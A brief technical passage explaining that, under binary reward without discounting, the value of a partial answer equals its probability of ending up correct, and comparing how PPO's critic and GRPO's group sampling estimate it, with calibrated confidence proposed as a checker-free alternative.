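With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no discounting, the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the finished answer will be right. PPO's critic estimates this probability, which a user would want to know, but developers normally use the estimate only to calculate advantages. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the share of right answers in a group sampled for the same question, which requires a checker that can recognise them. A model trained to state its confidence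 accurately can estimate the probability without a checker.
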